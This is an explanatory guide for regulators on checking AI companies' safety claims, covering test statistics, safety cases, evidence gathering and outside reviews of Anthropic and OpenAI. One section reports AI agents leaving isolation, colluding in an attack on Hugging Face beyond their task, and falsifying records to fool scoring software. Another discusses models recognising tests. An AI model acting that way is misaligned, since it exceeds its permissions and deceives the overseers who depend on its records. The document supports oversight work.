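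The ranking reflects how easily each kind of evidence can be tampered with, not how relevant it is. Regulators cannot use even an authentic log to determine how much risk is acceptable, and a safety case may be the only document in which the company addresses that question.

### How much 5 failures in 1,000 can prove

Even if the regulator confirms that the invented company ran its published test exactly as the system card describes, the 0.5 percent failure rate is still an estimate from a sample. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 5 failures in 1,000, it runs from 0.16 to 1.16 percent. The test would produce 5 or more failures only 2.5 percent of the time if the true rate were 0.16 percent, and 5 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 1.16 percent.

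The company promised a failure rate of at most 1 percent. Most of the range from its own test lies below that limit, but some lies above it, so the test does not establish whether the company kept its promise. The insider's 40 failures in 500 give an interval of about 6 to 11 percent, which is far above the limit but applies only to whatever version and safeguards that test covered.

A company might reach a more comfortable answer with a common shortcut,

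*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of tests. This gives 0.06 to 0.94 percent, and the company could announce that even the top of the range met its promise. But the shortcut treats the uncertainty as equal on both sides of the estimate, which works badly when failures are this rare. The company needed a bigger test. With 10 failures in 2,000, the observed rate would be the same but the more accurate method would give about 0.2 to 0.9 percent.

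Both methods allow only for chance, and they assume that the company ran one test. At a true rate of exactly 1 percent, one test has only about a 7 percent chance of a result this good, but a company that ran ten would get at least one about half the time:

1 − 0.934^10 ≈ 0.49

It would not need to invent anything. It could simply publish the best run.

The choice of requests can matter just as much. Suppose, as before, that the company's test mixed a few expert requests with many easier ones, and that they succeeded 8 percent and about 0.1 percent of the time. If experts make a share *s* of all serious attempts in real use, the overall failure rate is

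0.08*s* + 0.001(1 − *s*)

This exceeds 1 percent once *s* rises above about 0.11. The same safeguards would therefore be enough to keep the promise if experts made 5 percent of attempts, but not if they made 12 percent. To defend its mix, the company needs records of how people actually attack the model.

Tests of an older model version can overstate or understate the current version's safety, because retraining may fix one weakness and introduce another. The regulator should compare the version identifier in the test log with the one on the servers that customers use.

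The regulator should also compare the safeguards used in testing with those used in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes many conversations that ran without a safeguard that a test might include. Whatever Anthropic's reason, a failure rate measured with the filters on would not apply to those conversations.

### What medicine has measured

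Nobody has compared a large set of AI companies' internal safety tests with what the companies published. Medical researchers have been able to do this for drugs because American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration the plans and results of the trials they rely on for approval. The agency therefore has a fairly complete list of these trials, including the main outcome each company chose before seeing the data.

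In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients. They compared the agency's judgment of each trial with the version in medical journals.

| The agency's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with it | Published as a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
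| Successful | 38 | 37 | (the same 37) | 1 |
| Unsuccessful or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94 percent) appeared successful. In the agency's files, 51 percent of the trials were successful. The published data made the drugs look 32 percent more effective on average than the agency's data did, with a range of 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials from the agency's files, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

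Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. An AI company cannot blame a journal for results missing from its system card, because it publishes the card itself.

Lundh and colleagues (2017) looked more widely at funding in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which combines medical studies. They collected 75 papers that each compared industry-funded studies of drugs or devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were also less likely to match their results.

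The company-funded drug trials' methods looked no worse on the usual checks, and these trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The difference in results may come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising. But a regulator should not assume that a careful, well-documented test of an AI safeguard was also a demanding one.

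The medical percentages do not carry over to AI. A drug stays the same from trial to trial, while developers change a model constantly, so many unpublished AI tests were run on versions that no longer exist. But a drug trial takes months or years and costs millions of dollars, and a company can repeat many AI safety tests overnight. The company therefore has far more chances to pick a good result, and no public register shows how many times it ran a test.

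Turner's method of starting from the full list of tests and checking what happened to each one does carry over. Registration seems to have helped in medicine. In 2022 Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, most of them from a period of stricter registration rules. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, which is still under half but much better than the 3 of 36 in Turner's earlier study. An AI regulator could ask the company for a signed list of every misuse test on the launch model and its immediate predecessors, with the date of each test plan. If the regulator has the power to obtain the raw logs, it could then check the list against them.

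### Finding the step that carries a safety case

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a regulator with a small staff cannot examine every page equally closely. The regulator should find the step on which the conclusion depends, ask what evidence would refute it, and check whether anyone looked for that evidence.

The evidence that would refute a safety case depends on the kind of argument the company makes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that AI safety cases typically rely on one of three claims. A company may argue that the model is unable to do the harm, which a more determined tester might disprove. It may argue that safeguards would stop a capable model, and the regulator should then look for attacks and escapes that got past them. Or it may argue that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. Good behaviour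 in tests supports this last argument only if the model would behave the same way when it did not suspect a test.

In the worked case, the invented company might argue that its model is safe enough because fewer than 1 percent of serious attempts succeed. Most of its argument might be about the accuracy of the grading, but the conclusion depends on whether the 1,000 requests resemble those of real attackers. Records of successful misuse since the launch could show that they don't. If the company never searched for such records, its lack of examples is only weak evidence that they do.

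METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in this way. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Some of its evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people estimate such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

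METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A regulator needs to judge whether a company's conclusion is right separately from whether the company's evidence supports it, because a body that put the burden of proof on Anthropic would have had to reject the report even though its conclusion was probably right.

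Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is easier to examine in this way because its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", or roughly, that the models have no hidden, general tendency to act against their developer. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic concludes from each of these that such misalignment is "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

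Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could undermine the alignment assessment and, if earlier models also recognised their tests, the experience with those models. The regulator should therefore ask how Anthropic looked for test recognition, and how much confidence in Claim 3 would remain if both kinds of evidence were weak.

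Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", deserves similar attention because the other claims cover only the dangers that Anthropic thought to list. The best evidence against it would be an incident that fits none of those dangers. Anthropic does at least revise its conclusions after incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

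A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough", because a case that concludes the risk is "acceptable" cannot fail if only the company knows what that means. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The criteria are demanding, and frameworks have changed since 2025.

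### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

The August report also told the public that AI was making Anthropic's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic.

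*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public report differed from a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

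In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR was thus accusing Anthropic of understating the acceleration, not of inventing a figure. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal so close to the threshold.

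METR published a longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures alone cannot show that the August report was wrong, because they include later models and the main estimate is just under two.

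METR had unusually good access. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and internal forecasts, but didn't ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

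The public saw much less, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment about what that evidence showed.

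Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but called the details commercially sensitive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

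Anthropic's reason is a good one for keeping details from competitors, and arguably from the public, since a faster race could be dangerous, but it is a poor one for keeping them from a regulator. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. They admit that this will not remove a company's fear that a regulator may dislike what it reads.

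On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This is consistent with its August statement about the pace so far, but the threshold had always covered expectations too. A regulator investigating the August report would therefore want Anthropic's forecasts from July and August, which outsiders cannot see.

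METR's access and freedom have varied widely between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

| Review | Evidence used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Could review and edit it |
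| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| METR on research speed, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

A veto can distort the public record even if the company has never used it, because outsiders cannot count the reviews that never appeared. Readers of the antidepressant journals had the same problem. Money is less of a concern here, since METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. A regulator that relies on an outside review should ask for the agreement behind it and the draft written before the company commented.

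### Good reasons for leaving a test out

A company accused of hiding a bad result may have left it out for an ordinary reason. Testers discard results when they find that a script sent the same request twice, that the grader counted refusals as failures, or that the answers were in the model's training data. They also drop tests that have become so easy that they no longer measure anything, and The Next Web reports that this has happened to Anthropic's clearest evaluations of its models' research ability. A system card that included every failed experiment would be unreadable and probably mislead more people than it informed.

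Voluntarily publishing bad news should also count in a company's favour, or the company will have little reason to do so again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

The company may also be right that an employee saw only part of the evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. An employee who reported the twelvefold figure to a regulator would be describing their experience honestly, but faster coding does not shorten a training run. Even with wide access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted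 evidence, so two honest insiders could easily interpret the same data differently.

A regulator can check an innocent explanation by asking when the company first gave it and whether the company applied the same rule to good results. In the worked case, suppose the invented company says it dropped the 500-request test because the grading software was faulty. A message reporting the fault before anyone had seen the 40 failures would strongly support that explanation. If the company used the same software for the 1,000-request test and published that result, it would have to explain why the fault mattered only for the 500-request test. If it kept the transcripts, someone else can regrade them.

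## Obtaining records, witnesses and access to the model

An outsider can regrade a disputed test only if the company kept the transcripts and hands them over. The company may delete logs or retire a model for ordinary reasons while officials are still drafting their questions, so officials should first tell it to preserve its evidence. They should then get an index of its tests and incidents, use it to demand specific records, and interview staff without managers present. They should ask to run the model last, when they are likely to know which version they need and which safeguards should be on.

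### Preserving and listing the evidence

A regulator can order a company to preserve records on the first day, before deciding whether it believes the insider. In the worked case, the order would name both tests and cover the transcripts, scoring rules, filter settings, model versions and the software needed to run them. It should also require the invented company to switch off automatic deletion, including in messaging apps that erase conversations after a few days. The company can send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, computing the hash again will give a different code, so officials can check months later that a transcript is the original without having stored it themselves.

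A preservation order should require the company to be able to restore a model for a supervised test, because a model can be kept without being usable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This was sensible security, but it also meant that outside investigators could not query the model.

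The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is a good template for much of this. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence, and Alabama sent this one to OpenAI in August under the state's deceptive trade practices law. OpenAI had to preserve relevant documents and report any loss immediately. If a document no longer existed, the company had to identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. It also had to supply earlier versions of each document, say so when it had nothing to produce, and attach an affidavit of compliance. The state's lawyers specified the wording of an OpenAI blog post as it stood on 6 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* remarks that lawyers do this when they expect a page to change.

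Several of Alabama's 16 requests demand all documents or materials on a broad subject, such as the attack and the testing that led to it, and the state did not ask for an incident index first. Gizmodo (2026) reports that OpenAI had until 14 September to answer. Such broad demands are hard to satisfy and even harder to check, because officials who receive a million pages cannot easily tell what is missing. An incident index might run to only a few pages. For each incident, it would give the date, the model, the safeguard that failed, who noticed and when, and where the logs are. Officials could compare it with the insider's account, victims' records and the company's bills for computing power, and then demand the records behind the entries that matter.

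Alabama also told OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of "any model testing", with no limit on dates. Those people are probably the best witnesses available. But the request makes the company compile a list of its internal critics, which could deter other staff from raising concerns. A regulator could instead ask for the written complaints with code numbers in place of names, invite staff to contact it directly, and demand a name only when it needs that person's evidence.

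### Interviews without managers

Interviews work better after the documents have arrived, because an investigator can show a witness a dated message and ask what it meant. They also work better without managers present, because few engineers will criticise a launch decision in front of the manager who made it. In the worked case, the investigator would ask each tester separately which model version the 500 requests went to, who saw the result, and how the tester learned that it would not appear in the system card.

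Even when a regulator keeps managers out, the Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone whom a federal agency compels to appear bring a lawyer. Companies often offer witnesses one of their own lawyers, who may represent several witnesses at once and can tell the company what each one said. In *SEC v. Csapo* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not exclude a witness's chosen lawyer merely because he represented other people in the same investigation. The Commission needed concrete evidence that his presence would obstruct the investigation. A regulator should therefore tell witnesses early that they may choose a lawyer who does not work for the company, and press the company to pay for one.

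When a company has a lawyer in the matter, professional ethics rules generally require a government lawyer to get that lawyer's consent before questioning the company's senior managers or the employees whose conduct is at issue. The rules do not usually require consent to question former employees, so the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed would be easier to approach than their colleagues who still work there.

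### What the law lets a regulator demand

American agencies can demand documents on fairly slight grounds. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court said it is enough that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for the transcripts of the 500-request test would easily meet this standard, though a demand for every message in which anyone at the company mentioned safety might not.

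However, an agency usually cannot itself punish a company for refusing a subpoena. It has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company risks contempt penalties only if it disobeys the court. A company with good lawyers can delay for months this way, which may be longer than the disputed model stays on sale.

Entering a company's offices is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho refused to let a workplace safety inspector into its working areas without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the inspector needed one, but made it easier to get than a warrant in a criminal case. The inspector could either present specific evidence of a violation or show that the agency had picked the firm under a neutral plan. An insider's dated account of a named test would probably count as specific evidence.

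The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated trades, where inspectors may sometimes enter without a warrant. In a 2015 case it listed only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development is not on the list, so a legislature that wanted surprise inspections of AI developers should expect a legal challenge.

It is less clear whether an American investigator can make a company run a model. Subpoena cases mostly concern existing records. A lawsuit may help, because California's rules of civil procedure let one party inspect, copy, test or sample another's electronically stored information. Bonta could argue that these rules cover a supervised test of a model's weights. OpenAI could reply that restarting a model that has already attacked another company goes well beyond sampling a file.

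For models covered by the EU's AI Act, Article 91 lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the information it obtained is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions searching a company's offices or compelling its staff to give interviews.

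The Office has used the first of these powers in its formal requests from 24 August onwards. No use of Article 92 had become public by early December. Using that article would be a natural next step if the Office finds the companies' answers as inadequate as the documents they gave it earlier, though the Act's research exemption could still prevent it from getting access to experimental models.

### Matching access to the question

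More intrusive access is not always more useful. For example, a regulator cannot learn from a model's weights why a manager left out a test.

| Access | What it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, through an account | Whether the product on sale lets harmful requests through | How earlier or internal models behaved |
| Use with safeguards off | What the model is able to do, and how much each safeguard contributes | How often real users get past all the safeguards together |
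| Visible reasoning | What the model appeared to be trying to do, and whether it recognised a test | Anything the model did not write out |
| Internal weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, or internal signals suggest that the model recognises tests | What the company's staff knew and decided |
| Training and incident records | Where a behaviour came from, how often it occurred and who noticed | Whether the current version still behaves that way |

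In the worked case, the regulator mainly needs the records of both tests and of any training between them. It would also need to test the released model with the filters on and then off to find out whether they explain the gap between 8 percent and 0.5 percent. It has no obvious need for the weights, and not asking for them removes the company's best security objection.

Explaining why agents misbehaved requires much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out what METR wants for outside researchers after a serious incident. Researchers would be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use automated tools to search the training data for similar episodes. A deeper inquiry would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.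 METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations could establish the basic facts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an outside review deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for advanced AI in general. At Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

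A regulator should therefore check which level an outside review reached before treating it as an answer to an insider who alleges concealment, since auditors in a Level 1 review take on trust much of what such an insider disputes. The regulator can partly make up for this with powers that auditors lack, such as questioning witnesses under oath. It should also check the review's date, because the paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

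### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, shows how much outsiders can learn when they have to negotiate for access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. They spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so their investigation covered about a week of events.

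The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

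For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simpler, broader search and which partly overlapped with the first set. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on that last visit, so an honest report published after the second visit would have given a substantially different account.

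They also checked how complete their final set of transcripts was. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A regulator can check any company's records the same way, by taking items from one source and looking for matching records in another.

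METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, including the 700 or so that joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but their reasoning suggested that they were more interested in learning how its automatic scoring worked, often because their own task was impossible.

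At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained records that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring software. But METR expected that it had missed some, and said that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. When the model under investigation could have altered the raw logs, a regulator should therefore trust them less and compare them with logs from systems the agents never controlled. The victim's records are an obvious choice, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions.

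Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The model's work used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free. To avoid depending on the company under investigation, a regulator would need its own budget and, ideally, another developer's model to repeat a sample of the analysis.

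OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgment calls during editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

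In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They point out that the investigators never got access to the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They also list warnings that OpenAI missed, including one in late May, a month before the period that the company let outsiders examine.

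This last criticism matters most to a regulator because the agreed scope excluded whether the safeguards were adequate and what the company did about earlier warnings, which are the questions at the centre of most disputes between insiders and companies. California could use the report as evidence of what the agents did, but neither California nor OpenAI can use it to show whether OpenAI took proper precautions. The shortage of time and staff is easy to forgive in a first report, and OpenAI did provide more data when the investigators asked.

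### The rights of air-accident investigators

Cotra has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. The public does not have to in American aviation, where an airline must preserve the wreckage and records after a crash until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them. The Board's investigators can enter the site, inspect related records and facilities, and subpoena witnesses.

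| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and negotiated the questions | The Board decides |
| Evidence | OpenAI supplied it on request | The Board can inspect it or compel its production |
| The company's part | Host, and sole source of nearly all the data | Supplies engineers, who work under the Board's direction |
| The report | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The Board writes it, within legal limits such as those on cockpit recordings |

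The Board still depends on manufacturers' expertise, because few outsiders understand a new aircraft as well as the people who designed it. It therefore makes the manufacturer a party to the investigation, but it sets the terms and bars lawyers and insurers from being parties. An investigator of AI systems could use a company's engineers in the same way.

People find it easier to speak frankly to the Board because it cannot fine anyone or ground a fleet, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI regulator that can impose penalties would find it harder to get frank answers, which is an argument for giving accident investigation to a separate body. A crash is a clear trigger for an investigation, but an insider may report a weak safeguard before any harm occurs. A law modelled on aviation would therefore need another trigger, such as a specific complaint with some supporting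 record.

### The quarrel over California's subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued less than seven weeks later.

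The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says the company gave him its count of more than 80 incidents but refused to give detailed information about all those it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms.

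Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Pusateri's reply that OpenAI had engaged constructively "to share information". Pusateri's published remarks do not address the missing incident details. In August, before California's subpoena, another spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would give the relevant authorities a technical report once its review was complete. A company may well think a finished report is more useful than raw logs its own staff do not yet understand.

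On the public evidence, Bonta has the stronger case on the incident list. A company that can count more than 80 incidents must have some record of each, and OpenAI could have supplied dates and models while it argued over the rest. Seven weeks is a short time to search a large company's messages, and lawyers often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena and deliver documents in batches. OpenAI might also have good reason to withhold details of weaknesses that other organisations have not yet repaired, but neither point explains the lack of a list. Whether OpenAI was stonewalling more generally depends on the subpoenas' wording, the company's written objections and what it offered to produce later. The lawsuit allows a judge to go through those objections one at a time.

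### Trade secrets, privilege, security and privacy

Companies commonly give four reasons for refusing to hand over records. All of them can be valid, but they usually justify conditions on access rather than refusal.

Companies' most common objection to handing over records is that they contain trade secrets. The regulator should promise not to publish these secrets and should limit who reads them. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect such information, and American federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authority. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise what the auditors cannot see directly. The errors in METR's AI-assisted analysis are a reason to check such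 summaries against the originals.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions but said that privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A company can therefore withhold its lawyer's memo about the 40 failures, but not the test log, even if the lawyer has a copy. Regulators usually check privilege claims by requiring a privilege log, which describes each withheld document. Alabama required OpenAI to list each document's author, recipients, date and subject, and the reason for withholding it. If the two sides still disagree, a judge can read the document privately. European regulators may see more, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, that privilege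 does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

Security is the strongest reason for keeping material inside the company. Someone could use a transcript of a successful attack to repeat it, and a copy of the weights in a government office would give thieves a second target. The regulator can instead work on an isolated computer at the company, choose the tests itself, and take the results away. It should keep its own record of every request and answer so it does not have to ask the company later what happened.

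User privacy is a concern mainly when the evidence includes customers' conversations. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The order alarmed many users. OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new logs ended that September, and the judge later ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A safety regulator can often ask for less. To learn how often expert attackers target a model, for example, it can have the company run an agreed search and report the counts, then check a small anonymised sample itself. Internal test records, the main evidence in the worked case, may contain no customer data.

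### When missing evidence should count against a company

If a company still will not produce a record, or no longer has it, the regulator may be able to draw an adverse inference. In *UAW v. NLRB* (1972), an unfair labour practice case, an employer refused to produce records that the union had subpoenaed. The federal appeals court explained that a party normally offers evidence that helps it, so failing to produce relevant evidence it controls suggests that the evidence is unfavourable. The inference does not require a subpoena, but defying one strengthens it.

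Regulators should be more cautious when records have been lost. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace the information. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule's drafters reasoned that information lost through carelessness might have favoured either party, including the one that lost it. Rule 37(e) binds federal courts and not agencies or California's courts, but an AI regulator would do well to adopt the same distinction between carelessness and intent.

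An inference against the company is fair if it controlled the record, knew that it had to keep or produce it, and has no convincing explanation for failing to do so. The regulator should also have offered the protections described above, so that confidentiality is no longer an excuse. But California's Evidence Code forbids any inference from a valid claim of privilege, because the privilege would otherwise be worth little.

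In the worked case, the regulator had estimated a 0.81 probability that the invented company ran the bad test and left it out, and a 0.5 probability that the test used the version later released. The company says it retrained the model after the test but produces no training records. Suppose a company that had retrained its model would produce the records 90 percent of the time, while one that had not would have none to produce. A failure to produce records is then ten times as likely if there was no retraining, so the probability that the test used the released version rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. The probability that the company ran a bad test on the released version and left it out rises from about 0.4 to 0.74, which is above the ordinary civil standard.

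Suppose instead that the company had a written policy of deleting training records after 60 days, and the regulator's preservation order arrived after 90. Even a company that had retrained might then fail to produce the records 70 percent of the time. The even chance rises only to about 0.59 and the combined probability to 0.48, just short of the standard. The company's failure to produce records is therefore good evidence against it only in the first version.

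## Testing the safeguards independently

Even if a company has lost its old transcripts, the regulator can test the model that customers use now. A new test can be fairer than the evidence either side has offered so far, because the company and the insider can agree in writing on what it will measure and what will count as a pass before anyone knows the result. If they do, neither can easily reject the outcome.

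### Rules to settle before the first request

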